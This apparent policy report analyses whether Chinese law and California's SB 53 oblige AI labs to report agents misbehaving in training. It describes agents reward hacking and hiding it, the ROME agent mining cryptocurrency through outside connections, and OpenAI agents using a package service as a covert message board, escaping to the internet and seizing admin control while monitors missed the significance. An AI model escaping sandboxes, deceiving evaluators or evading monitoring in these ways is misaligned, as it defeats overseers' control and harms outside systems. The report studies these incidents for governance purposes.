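The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise (Article 3), which includes training logs and model weights. Under Article 29, a company that finds a risk, such as a defect or vulnerability, must fix it at once, but it has to report only when a data security incident occurs. If an agent copied its own weights to an outside server, the lab could hardly deny that this was an incident. An open connection through which no data had passed would be only a risk, which Article 29 would require the lab to fix but not to report.

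Article 11 of the Network Data Security Regulations also requires companies to report incidents. Both texts require reporting "in accordance with regulations" (按照规定), so a lab could argue that it need not report a small incident unless another rule specifies where to send the report. The CAC's incident rules don't specify this for incidents below their thresholds.

The Personal Information Protection Law is stricter. Under Article 57, a company must notify the authorities when personal information has been leaked, altered or lost, or when this "may" happen (可能发生). The Chinese wording has no tense, so it could mean a suspected leak or the danger of a future one. The duty applies however few people are affected. If the company's countermeasures effectively prevent harm, it need not notify the individuals affected, but it must still notify the authorities. This is the only data rule that clearly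 covers a near miss.

The ROME team would have had such a duty if the agent's connection had given an outsider access to personal information. Nobody has reported that the training servers held any. Many labs train on text that contains personal information, and they would have to check what an escaped agent could reach before concluding that they had nothing to report.

The law defines the responsible company as the one that decides the purpose and method of processing (Article 73). When an agent takes records from another company, that company must therefore notify the authorities. The theft of 40,000 records, which fell below the threshold in the incident rules, is reportable under this law. It is less clear whether the lab is also responsible, because it now holds the records but its staff never decided to collect them.

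### Signs of an emergency

The revised Emergency Response Law, in force since 1 November 2024, imposes the widest reporting duty. Under Article 60, any citizen or organisation that discovers an emergency, or abnormal signs that one may occur, must report it immediately. This duty applies whether or not the organisation has released a product or runs a network.

The definition of an emergency limits the duty. Article 2 defines an emergency as a natural disaster, accident disaster, public health event or social security event that occurs suddenly, causes or may cause serious harm to society, and requires an emergency response. The law does not specify whether a cyberattack or a runaway AI agent belongs to one of these categories, so much depends on the emergency plans that the State Council draws up under Article 26. If those plans treat network security incidents as accident disasters, a large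 attack by an agent would easily qualify, but cryptocurrency mining on a developer's own servers would not, because it does not threaten serious harm to society.

A tendency that a model learned in training could be an "abnormal sign" if it threatened grave enough harm. Article 35 could also apply, since it requires every organisation to identify hazards and to report, as regulations provide, on emergencies that might occur on its premises or in its work. Neither article mentions AI, and a lab that saw its model cheat or probe a network would not normally think to report it to the local government.

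Enforcement is also weak. China Daily's *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies* (2024) emphasises Article 61's ban on concealing information and obstructing other people's reports. But the disciplinary penalties for concealment in Article 95 apply to officials. Article 96 fines companies for failing to prevent an emergency or remove a known hazard, and only if a sufficiently serious emergency follows. It does not fine companies just for staying silent.

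### The four cases

| Case | What could require a report | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cheating in training, no outside effect | A vulnerability in a product the lab sells, if the agent used one to cheat | The cheating |
| 2. The ROME incident | A vulnerability in a cloud product, or personal information that outsiders could reach | The mining, or an outside connection that exposed no personal information |
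| 3. A break-in by an agent in training | The victim's personal information; a threat of serious harm to society | The agent's tendency to break in, unless it threatens an emergency |
| 4. The same conduct after release | All of the above, and the agent's conduct as a defect or risk in a service | Conduct that poses no security risk |

In case 2, Alibaba Cloud's position may differ from that of the research teams. It sells cloud products, so if ROME had exploited a flaw in one of them, Alibaba Cloud would have had two days to report it. The report would have described the cloud product and could have left out that an AI agent found the flaw.

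Suppose an agent in training gets into a power company's control network, changes nothing and disconnects. If the agent exploited a vulnerability in a commercial product, the product's supplier must report the flaw once it finds out. If the agent had no access to personal information, Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law does not apply, and only the Emergency Response Law could oblige the lab itself to report the danger. The lab might argue that the danger ended when the agent disconnected, but that would be hard to defend while the lab was still training the same model.

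## Research ethics review: rules that apply to development itself

China's rules on AI services mostly apply once a company releases a product. Its research ethics rules apply earlier, because they govern research and development itself. Since spring 2026 they have included measures written for AI, which require the leader of a reviewed project to report changes in ethical risk. But the report goes to an ethics committee, usually the company's own. The matter goes on to a government body only if the project is on a short list of high-risk work, and even then the rules set no deadline in hours or days.

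### The two sets of measures

In September 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued *科技伦理审查办法（试行）*, trial measures for ethics review in every field from stem cells to algorithms. They took effect that December. A draft for AI followed in August 2025, and CSET translated it under the title *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*.

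The final AI measures are dated 20 March 2026 and, according to Han Kun, were published and took effect on 2 April. MIIT issued them with nine other bodies, including the CAC, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the central bank, according to *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The general measures apply to matters the AI measures do not cover (Article 35).

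Both sets of measures appear to rank below departmental rules, because the ministries circulated them with a numbered joint notice. The head of a ministry publishes a departmental rule by signing an order (Article 96 of the Legislation Law). Documents ranking below departmental rules cannot create penalties, which would explain why the AI measures leave punishment to other laws.

### Committees and applications

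Article 9 of the AI measures makes universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies responsible for reviewing their own AI work (full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, 2026). They must set up an ethics committee. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) points out that the draft had asked for one only "where conditions permit", a phrase the final text dropped.

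The duty to have a committee may still not apply to every lab. Article 9 requires a committee "in accordance with" Article 4 of the general measures, which requires one only if an organisation's research touches on "ethically sensitive fields", a term it does not define. A lab could argue that writing better code is not a sensitive field. A lab that has no committee, or whose committee is not able to do the review, must send projects that need review to an outside service centre, which local authorities or ministries supervise.

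A committee needs at least seven members. They must include experts in the technology, ethics and law, and at least one person from outside the organisation. SESEC gives a figure of five, which is the quorum for a meeting. The company pays for the committee and must let it work independently.

The project leader's application must contain three things (Article 12):

- a plan covering the project's aims, staff, funding, algorithms, data sources, testing methods, expected products and users
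- an assessment of ethical risks, with measures for monitoring them and a plan for emergencies
- a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, reject it or send it back for changes and another review. Among other things, it checks whether people can control and intervene in the system, whether the team has plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies, and whether logs record each stage (Article 15). These checks make sense for an agent with a command line, and a team that handled them properly would be better prepared for an incident like ROME, whether or not it had to report one.

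### The second review by outside experts

Three kinds of development need a second review, by experts whom a provincial authority or a central ministry convenes:

1. systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
2. models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
3. highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

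A coding agent fits the third description only in part, because it is highly autonomous but a programming exercise is not an obviously dangerous setting. CSET's introduction to its translation of the general measures, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, paraphrases the same item as systems that could endanger human life, which would exclude most coding agents. But the Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so an agent that a lab trains to find and exploit software flaws is arguably a system for settings with security risks.

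The second item could cover the general-purpose model a lab builds its agent from, since a popular chatbot can influence opinion. But Article 26 allows companies to skip the expert review where the rules on deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI already require registration, filing or approval and include ethics among the things regulators check. MIIT's explanation of the measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents this as reducing the burden on companies. Neither text makes clear whether the exemption applies during training, when the filing for a public service may be months away. If it does, the models most likely to be on the list because of their influence on opinion could avoid the expert review, and it is unclear whether the later filing would have to cover what happened in training.

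No article of the AI measures requires companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs' introduction to its translation claims that they must.

### Reporting a project and reporting an event

Companies must register their committees and listed projects on a national platform run by the Ministry of Science and Technology. This gives the state information about research before release, which the filing system does not reliably do. But most of these submissions are due on set dates or after a project is approved, not in response to an accident.

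| What the company or project leader submits | When | To whom | Would it reveal an agent's misconduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's members, charter and working rules | Within 30 days of setting it up | National platform | No |
| A listed project's plan and review results | Within 30 days of approval, with updates when they change | National platform | Only if the misconduct changes the plan or leads to a new review |
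| Reports on the committee's work and on listed projects | By 31 March for the previous year | National platform | Possibly, but up to 15 months late |
| A change in ethical risk | "Promptly" | The committee or service centre | Yes |
| A request for a new expert review after a major change in a listed project's risk | No deadline | Provincial authority or ministry | Probably |

The first three rows are duties to report a project or an organisation, and only the last two arise from something that happens while the project is running.

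### When the risk changes after approval

Under Article 17 of the AI measures, the project leader must promptly identify changes in ethical risk and report them to the committee or service centre. The committee can suspend or end the project. It must also carry out follow-up reviews, generally at least once a year, or every six months for listed projects.

Article 20 of the general measures is slightly narrower than Article 17, which does not limit the causes of a change in risk. Article 20 refers to changes in risk that may result from adjustments to the plan, changes in the outside environment "and so on" (等). An agent's unexpected attack on a server is neither of these, so Article 20 applies only if "and so on" covers it.

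The meaning of "change" is still open to argument. A lab could contend that its agent's tendency to escape existed from the start, so the team has only learned about the risk and the risk itself hasn't changed. That reading would defeat much of the article's purpose, because a committee approves a project based on what its leader knows at the time. A lab would have a better case for not reporting a minor sandbox escape if its original application had already described such escapes as likely.

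For most projects, neither set of measures requires a committee or service centre to pass the report to a regulator, even though officials supervise service centres. Under Article 25, however, if the ethical risk of a listed project changes significantly, the committee must review the project again and the company must apply for a new expert review, which involves the authorities.

Suppose a private lab's listed project receives approval on 10 January. The lab must register it by 9 February. On 5 April the agent attacks an outside server, and the project leader tells the committee the next day. If the committee takes the full 30 days for its new review, the lab might apply for expert review on 7 May, and the provincial authority would first hear of the attack more than a month after it happened. The experts would have until 6 June to give their opinion. If the project were not on the list,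 the measures would not require anyone to tell the authority about the attack.

Article 27 of the AI measures allows 72 hours for an emergency ethics review, for instance of research that a public emergency makes urgent. The 72-hour limit is not a deadline for reporting an accident.

Neither the general measures nor the AI measures specify a penalty for reporting a change in risk late or not at all. Article 47 of the general measures lists violations such as obtaining approval by fraud, starting without approval and going beyond what the committee approved. Failing to report a change in risk is not on the list and would have to come under "other" violations. Penalties depend on other legislation, and Article 32 of the AI measures names the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Science and Technology Progress Law. The first three punish breaches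 of their own articles, and failing to report to an ethics committee does not obviously breach any of them. The Science and Technology Progress Law is the closest fit because both sets of measures are based on it.

The company is also the first to investigate suspected violations within it. If the company or its head is the suspect, the case goes instead to the body above it or, if there is none, to the provincial science and technology authority (Article 49 of the general measures). Anyone may complain to the company or the authorities about a breach of research ethics (Article 46). An engineer who saw a project leader conceal an incident could therefore report it to the government, but has no duty to do so.

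### Whether training a coding agent needs review

This matters only if the project needed review. Article 2 of the AI measures covers research and development in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The company makes the first judgement, because under the general measures it assesses the risks itself and applies for review if the project falls within their scope.

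Ordinary reinforcement learning on programming tasks does not clearly meet that test. A team could honestly expect its agent to fix bugs in a sandbox and see no threat to any of the listed interests. The project might still fall under the general measures because of its training data, since they cover research that uses personal information, and public code often contains names and email addresses. But that review would naturally focus on privacy.

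The better argument for review is that loss of control is an ethical risk. Article 3 of the AI measures lists "controllable and trustworthy" AI as a principle. Ethical norms published earlier by the Ministry of Science and Technology, *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021), require that people be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI always remain under human control. *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), by a research institute under MIIT, lists loss of control as one of five ethical risks of AI.

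However, control is a principle for projects within the scope of the measures, and Article 2 does not list it among the interests that bring a project into scope. Officials also tend to have other dangers in mind. MIIT's explanation mentions algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) names discrimination and emotional dependence.

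Whether a project needs ethics review may also depend on where the lab is. Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued a guide to ethics review, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), that lists AI research and development itself among the activities needing review. A lab there would find it harder to argue that its coding agent was exempt.

Under the wording of the national rules, a lab could probably defend not seeking review for an ordinary coding agent, but that defence weakens as more agents misbehave. A team that has read about ROME would struggle to argue that it could not foresee an escape. If the lab does seek review and the committee considers the risks no greater than those of daily life, two members can conduct the review under a simplified procedure (Articles 19 and 20).

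The measures also do not specify whether a "project" is a single training run, a model or a whole research programme. A lab that obtained one approval for years of agent training would have a continuing duty to report changes in risk. If a lab instead treated each run as a separate project, a dangerous run might end before anyone considered reporting it.

### The first three cases

In case 1, a model cheats its grader and hides the cheating. Reward hacking is so common that a competent application for ethics review would already mention it, so an ordinary instance wouldn't change the risks put before the committee. If the model persistently concealed its cheating, the project leader would have good reason to tell the committee, because the concealment would cast doubt on the team's ability to monitor the model. The government would not normally hear about the case.

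Case 2 is the ROME incident. The alerts came before the AI measures existed, so only the general measures could have applied. No public record shows whether a committee had reviewed the project. If one had, the team arguably had to report the agent's conduct to it under Article 20. The argument for reporting became stronger once the team changed its training in response, because that looks like an adjustment to the plan. Under today's rules the duty would be clearer and would arise at the latest when the team matched the firewall's alerts with its training logs, regardless of the value of the lost computing power.

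In case 3, the agent breaks into another company's systems. This is the easiest case to connect with public order, and a project leader could not credibly claim that the risk was unchanged. The committee should consider stopping the training. But the measures do not require anyone to warn the victim, or to report to the authorities unless the project is on the list. If the lab continued training without telling its committee, the authorities might accuse it of going beyond the approved plan, which is a violation under Article 47.

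### How close this comes to a training-stage duty

Ethics review is arguably China's nearest equivalent to a duty to report dangerous behaviour in training. It applies before release, whether or not the lab runs a public service. It requires no harm or minimum loss, so it can cover near misses and even hazards. The duty falls on a named person who is likely to understand what the agent did, and whoever receives the report can stop the work. The CAC's incident rules set a firmer deadline and send reports to the government, but they would probably not have covered ROME. For listed projects, the ethics rules can also bring a change in risk to officials' attention.

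The main weakness of these rules is that reports go to a committee the company appoints and pays for. Even with an outside member, the committee may be slow to suspend a valuable training run, and what it learns does not help a regulator or another lab running the same kind of agent. For most projects the rules require only internal escalation, though a few have a channel to the government. Coverage is also a problem, because a lab that decides its project is outside Article 2 never acquires a duty to report changes in it.

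There are also few practical examples to draw on. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) describes a pilot that MIIT ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026. Provincial authorities had to conduct at least three expert reviews, a small number given that Chinese labs were training agents on a very large scale at the time. The pilot also called for a database of ethical risk cases and a network across three levels of government for sharing information, reporting risks and giving early warnings. The network could eventually pass information about incidents from committees to officials, but SESEC's account mentions no duty on companies to report them.

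In August, MIIT announced plans to monitor AI security risks, share information about them and build a database of vulnerabilities in AI products, according to The Beijing News' *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026). Neither that announcement nor the ministry's explanation of the measures names a company punished for skipping a review or hiding a risk. Scholars' draft AI laws would widen ethics review, but none is in force.

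When China's first national society for science and technology ethics opened in late November, Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that ethical positions are hard to put into practice because they have principles but lack concrete yardsticks (Science and Technology Daily, *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*, 2026). A project leader faces this problem when deciding whether an agent's odd network traffic is a "change in ethical risk".

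## Standards, safety frameworks and draft laws

A project leader who has to decide whether an agent's unusual network traffic counts as a change in ethical risk could consult technical standards for guidance. The standards committee TC260 now officially describes models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. But its frameworks and guides are only recommendations and cannot create a reporting duty. An AI law could create one, but so far only legal scholars have published drafts.

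### The emergency response guide

On 22 September 2025, TC260 released a practice guide on emergency response for generative AI services. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, the guide gives companies a framework for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. It contains little on frontier risks, the dangers specific to the most advanced models.

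Whether a company must report an incident to the CAC depends on the annex to the CAC's incident measures, not on how the company grades the incident under the guide. An agent's escape could therefore rank high on the company's own scale and still not be reportable.

TC260 wrote the guide for AI services, but a lab could use its procedures for a training cluster. A lab that bases its emergency plan on official guidance can more easily show that it took precautions, which could reduce its penalty after a harmful incident if it also reports in time. The guide does not add to the events that a company must report.

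A company can also respond well to an incident without telling anyone outside. Researchers at Tianjin University have built AIR, a system that detects failures in a running agent, guides the agent through containment and recovery, and writes new rules to block similar failures. It succeeded more than 90% of the time in tests on several kinds of agent, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, another issue of the newsletter. If such a system stopped an escape before it caused harm, the lab would have no incident to report under the CAC's measures.

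### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the changes in a 2026 China Daily article, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*. Version 1.0 focused on risks within AI systems and risks from their use. Version 2.0 added principles for trustworthy AI and covered wider effects, such as those on employment and ethics. Version 3.0 pays closer attention to agents, because models now carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

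The CAC guided the work on version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, and its data and technology centre helped write it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260 released the framework on 14 September 2026, two weeks after Wang Lihong of the CAC warned about escapes from test environments.

TC260's official *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期) among the risks of models themselves. It says a model trying to complete a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around security protections, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box beside this passage cites industry reports, without naming companies, of models that exploited flaws or wrong settings in their environment to score better on tests, broke through their isolation and intruded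 into real outside systems.

A later passage covers agents that start cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. According to the passage, if sandboxes and real-time monitoring are inadequate, a model's abnormal reasoning can turn directly into real operations, which in severe cases could cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning.

These descriptions match the four cases closely.

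| Case | Corresponding risk in Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|
| 1. Cheating in training, no outside effect | Deceiving evaluators and concealing past actions (2.1.1) |
| 2. The ROME incident | Taking permissions and outside resources without authorisation (2.1.1) |
| 3. A break-in by an agent in training | Breaking through isolation and intruding into real systems (2.1.1); autonomous cyberattacks (2.2.3) |
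| 4. The same conduct after release | The same risks, and an agent using tools beyond its permissions (2.2.1) |

Section 2.1.4 also lists hijacked training tasks and the malicious consumption of computing power. ROME's mining had a similar effect, although "malicious" describes an outside attacker better than an agent.

The Framework could influence how officials apply binding rules. The CAC's incident measures include a catch-all for threats to the public interest. An official who wanted to apply it to an escaped agent could now cite the Framework, which was written under the CAC's guidance and treats such escapes as a serious risk. A lab could reply that a list of risks does not establish how serious a particular event was, and that the event had stayed below every numerical threshold.

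### What version 3.0 asks of developers

Version 3.0 covers development as well as services. Its principles call for clear safety responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users (1.3). Section 5 gives guidelines first for research and development, then for deployment, operation and use. A report by the state broadcaster CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), describes companies as responsible for building safety requirements into design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal, and for having internal management and emergency systems to find, trace and deal with problems. A lab that followed this advice during training would be more likely to notice an incident like ROME.

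The Framework calls for a system of "laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" to keep AI under human control (1.5). The Chinese verb, 推动构建, means to promote the building of something, so the sentence sets a policy goal and does not require labs to warn anyone.

CNR also reports a proposal by Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance that industry bodies pass information about incidents, official notices and other shareable knowledge to organisations that use AI and to security firms. Other labs might learn from such an exchange, which the rules on ethics committees do not provide for. But the proposal concerns information that industry bodies already have, so a lab would still be free to keep an incident to itself.

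Officials and researchers interviewed about version 3.0 talked more about testing. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC centre that helped write it, wanted regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a mix of companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Such checks could easily miss an escape that happened months earlier in a training run.

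The Framework also promotes "sandbox" regulation (1.1), in which regulators let companies try out new technology under controlled conditions and tolerate some mistakes. Regulators could make incident reporting a condition of joining a sandbox, but this would bind only the companies that joined.

Wen described version 3.0 as a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also found version 2.0 non-binding, but thought it might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs interprets the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence while holding back from new binding rules.

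AI Safety in China reported that, before version 3.0, a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI) a medium-to-low governance priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The preface to version 3.0, by contrast, says AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and calls for vigilance about whether humans will lose control of the technology's speed and direction.

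### Standards for agents

Work on agent standards sped up in early 2026 because of OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly among Chinese users. MIIT warned of security risks in some versions through its vulnerability database on 5 February, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, warned in March about hidden instructions in web pages, malicious plugins and misread requests. TC260 then drafted a practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw, according to AI Safety in China. The guide covers a product already in use, so it has little relevance to a lab's training runs.

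On 20 March TC260 announced a working group on AI safety, WG9. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, and its vice-chairs include experts from CNCERT and a research institute of the police ministry. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's priorities for the year, published in April, included agent safety and a system for grading the security of AI applications.

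TC260 also published a 90-page report on agent safety in spring 2026. It sorts the risks by four agent abilities (perception, planning, memory and action) and identifies 11 threats, with countermeasures for each. Most of the threats are near-term operational problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But the countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI took as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

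The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. Their topics include security testing, connections between agents, cooperation among several agents and the classification of agent applications. A general security framework for agents is first on the list of six. By mid-May, WG9 was discussing 16 proposed national standards on AI safety, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

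Concordia AI's accounts of the agent report, the year's priorities and the OpenClaw guide do not mention a duty to report incidents to a regulator. Among the proposed standards, a reporting clause would fit most naturally in the general security framework, which could define an agent security incident and specify who should be told about it, but the clause would only be a recommendation.

The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) took effect on 10 October 2025. It is a group standard, which under the Standardization Law an association's members adopt by agreement and others may adopt voluntarily. It therefore does not bind a lab that has not adopted it.

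Another state-backed approach is to test agents for dangerous tendencies. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, added deception and loss of control to its AI safety benchmark. Its tests could show whether a model tends to hide what it has done. But CAICT has so far published its results without naming the models, and its test plans for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the risks in the new benchmark.

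Chinese regulators sometimes impose a binding duty to contact someone after a particular event. The CAC's rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, require a provider to intervene when a user is in serious danger, for instance from suicidal thoughts, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact (Article 13). The rules apply only to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, so they do not cover coding agents.

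### How a recommended standard becomes binding

A recommended standard can acquire legal or practical force in several ways, and one of them has already worked for cybersecurity incidents.

| Route | How it gives a standard force | Effect on incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| A binding rule cites or adapts it | Operators must follow the rule | The CAC drew on GB/T 20986-2023 for its incident thresholds, which do not mention AI agents |
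| Officials use it to review filings | A company that ignores it may not get approval | GB/T 45654-2025 calls for tests and records, but does not tell companies to send in reports of incidents |
| A buyer puts it in a contract | The supplier breaks the contract if it does not comply | A contract could require reports to the buyer, but not normally to a regulator |
| A company publicly declares that it follows it | Its products and services must meet the declared requirements (Standardization Law, Article 27) | Little effect in training, when there may be no product or service |

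The incident measures put grades from a standard into a binding rule. Grades that a company could once treat as advice now help determine whether it has to report. The CAC could do the same with a future standard on agent incidents without a new statute, because the Cybersecurity Law already gives it a legal basis.

In a filing review, a provincial official could ask for evidence that an applicant followed TC260's emergency guide, and a company that wanted to launch soon would probably supply it. But the request would come too late for officials to learn of an escape while training was still under way.

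Procurement terms could cover training if the buyer also hosted it. A cloud company might require labs that rent its processors to tell it immediately when an agent leaves its sandbox, since the agent may be probing the company's network. The company would then have to decide whether it had its own duty to report to the CAC, and the existing reporting thresholds would still apply.

None of these standards, frameworks or draft laws has yet created a known duty for labs to report an agent's misconduct in training. The next step may also take time. TC260 published a plan for AI safety standards in January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the Framework. According to AI Safety in China, TC260 had not updated the plan for version 2.0 by spring 2026, at least six months after that version came out.

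### The scholars' draft laws

Several groups of Chinese legal scholars have written model AI laws. The government commissions some research of this kind and ignores much of it. According to Geopolitechs, many academic debates on AI governance have had limited influence on policy. The drafts are still a useful guide to what a future law might contain.

| Draft or proposal | Who would have duties | What it says about dangerous behaviour | Stage |
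|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), outline of Model Law 4.0, spring 2026 | Developers of foundation models and agents | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response for extreme risks | Full life cycle |
| China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), research agenda, spring 2026 | Left open | Risk warnings, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks | Full life cycle |
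| Nanjing University, Basic Law 1.0, April 2026 | Developers, providers, deployers and users | Duties that vary by role and risk, with details left to later rules | Depends on later rules |
| Zhejiang University, draft 2.0, November 2026 | Those who provide or deploy agents | Limits on an agent's authority, and liability for damage | Mainly use |

The CASS outline comes closest to addressing dangerous behaviour in training. Its fourth point would require developers to monitor and assess the risk of systemic or catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or cascading failures, and to take technical measures against them. The sixth point extends these requirements to agents. A lab would therefore have duties before release, whereas the Interim Measures for generative AI exclude research. But AI Safety in China's summary of the outline gives no recipient or deadline for a report, and "early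 warning" could equally mean an alarm inside the company or a message to the authorities. The threshold of a systemic or catastrophic crisis might also be too high to cover ROME's mining or an ordinary break-in.

In spring 2026, scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) published a list of research topics rather than draft legal provisions. They argued that AI risks are shifting from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme" as models become more capable, and that the law needs procedures for warnings and emergencies. Their agenda supports a reporting duty in principle but leaves the details to the law's drafters.

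The Nanjing draft is 13 pages long, less than half the length of the earlier CASS and CUPL proposals. Article 26 classifies some systems that can make automated decisions as high-risk if they could trigger systemic risk, and a powerful coding agent might qualify. But the draft leaves the specifics to departmental rules and other instruments by design. Its lead author, Chen Kun, has argued for a basic law alongside separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. A duty to report incidents would fit most naturally in the statute on risk, which is not part of this draft.

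Scholars at Zhejiang University released the first version of their proposed AI law in October 2026. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), the draft is meant to address companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Companies might make similar complaints about a separate reporting system for AI agents, because they already have many reporting duties.

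Their second version, released on 7 November, is more specific about agents. *2026: PRC National People's Congress Gathers Inputs for 2027 AI Law Draft* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a Chinese news report on it. Under this version, a person who delegates a task to an agent must be able to define its purpose, its limits and how long the agent's authority lasts, and can suspend or revoke that authority. The agent may not widen its own powers by reinterpreting the task or calling on other tools. For example, an agent asked only to compare prices at two restaurants may not place an order.

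ROME did roughly what this rule forbids, but the rule covers agents that someone provides or deploys to act on another person's behalf. In a training run, the tasks are exercises and nobody has delegated real authority to the agent. The rules described in the news report also concern authorisation, access to platforms, the legal validity of an agent's acts and liability, so a breach might lead to a claim for damages without anyone having to report it to a regulator.

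An earlier update to one of the expert drafts added protection for whistleblowers, according to AI Safety in China. This could help an engineer who wanted to tell the authorities about a concealed escape. But the state would depend on someone choosing to come forward, and the company would still have no legal duty to report the escape.

### Where official legislation stands

According to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), the State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law. In April 2026, however, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that a systematic one would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. By July, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) was reporting that China intended to speed up legislation on AI governance.

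Cowhig expects the National People's Congress to discuss a draft AI law in 2027 and pass it that year or in 2028. That timetable is uncertain because Cowhig's blog post relies heavily on an answer from ChatGPT and quotes no official announcement. The government does not appear to have published a draft of its own. Until it does, nobody can tell whether the law would require incident reports, or whether it would exclude research as the Interim Measures do.

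China may also continue to add AI provisions to existing laws. AI Safety in China interpreted the 2025 Cybersecurity Law amendment, which added an article on AI, as part of that strategy.

### The text most likely to create a duty

Of the current proposals, the CASS Model Law 4.0 is the most likely to create a duty to report dangerous agent behaviour found during training. It would bind developers, apply throughout a model's life and cover agents. As outlined, its only clear requirement is that labs monitor dangerous behaviour and respond to it. Lawmakers would still have to add an explicit duty to report, with a recipient, a deadline and a trigger less severe than catastrophe.

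An amendment to the CAC's incident measures could achieve much of this sooner. The measures already cover labs without a public service and specify who must receive reports and by when. The CAC could list an AI agent's unauthorised access to outside systems in the annex as a "relatively large" incident, whatever the financial loss. It would also have to make clear that the agent's operator, as well as the victim, must report. Together, these changes would cover case 3. The measures would still not cover an escape that caused no harm unless the CAC also removed the harm requirement from the definition of an incident.

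## United States: critical safety incidents under state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state since 1 January 2026. Unlike the Chinese reporting rules, it deals specifically with AI developers and accidents involving their own models. But it probably did not oblige OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require deaths, injuries or enormous losses, and the fourth requires the developer to make a difficult judgement.

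### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident is the best-documented example of case 3, in which an agent still in training or internal testing gets into another company's systems. It involved two models. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it Internal Model 1 (IM1). The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, during the incident, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* by LawAI, a legal research institute.

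The trouble started during reinforcement learning in May. Many of the agents had no internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a service that OpenAI hosted. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

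Several people at OpenAI saw parts of this. According to the company's technical report, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. The agents' activity then overloaded the package service, which failed on 4 July. Investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not yet understand the message board's significance, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

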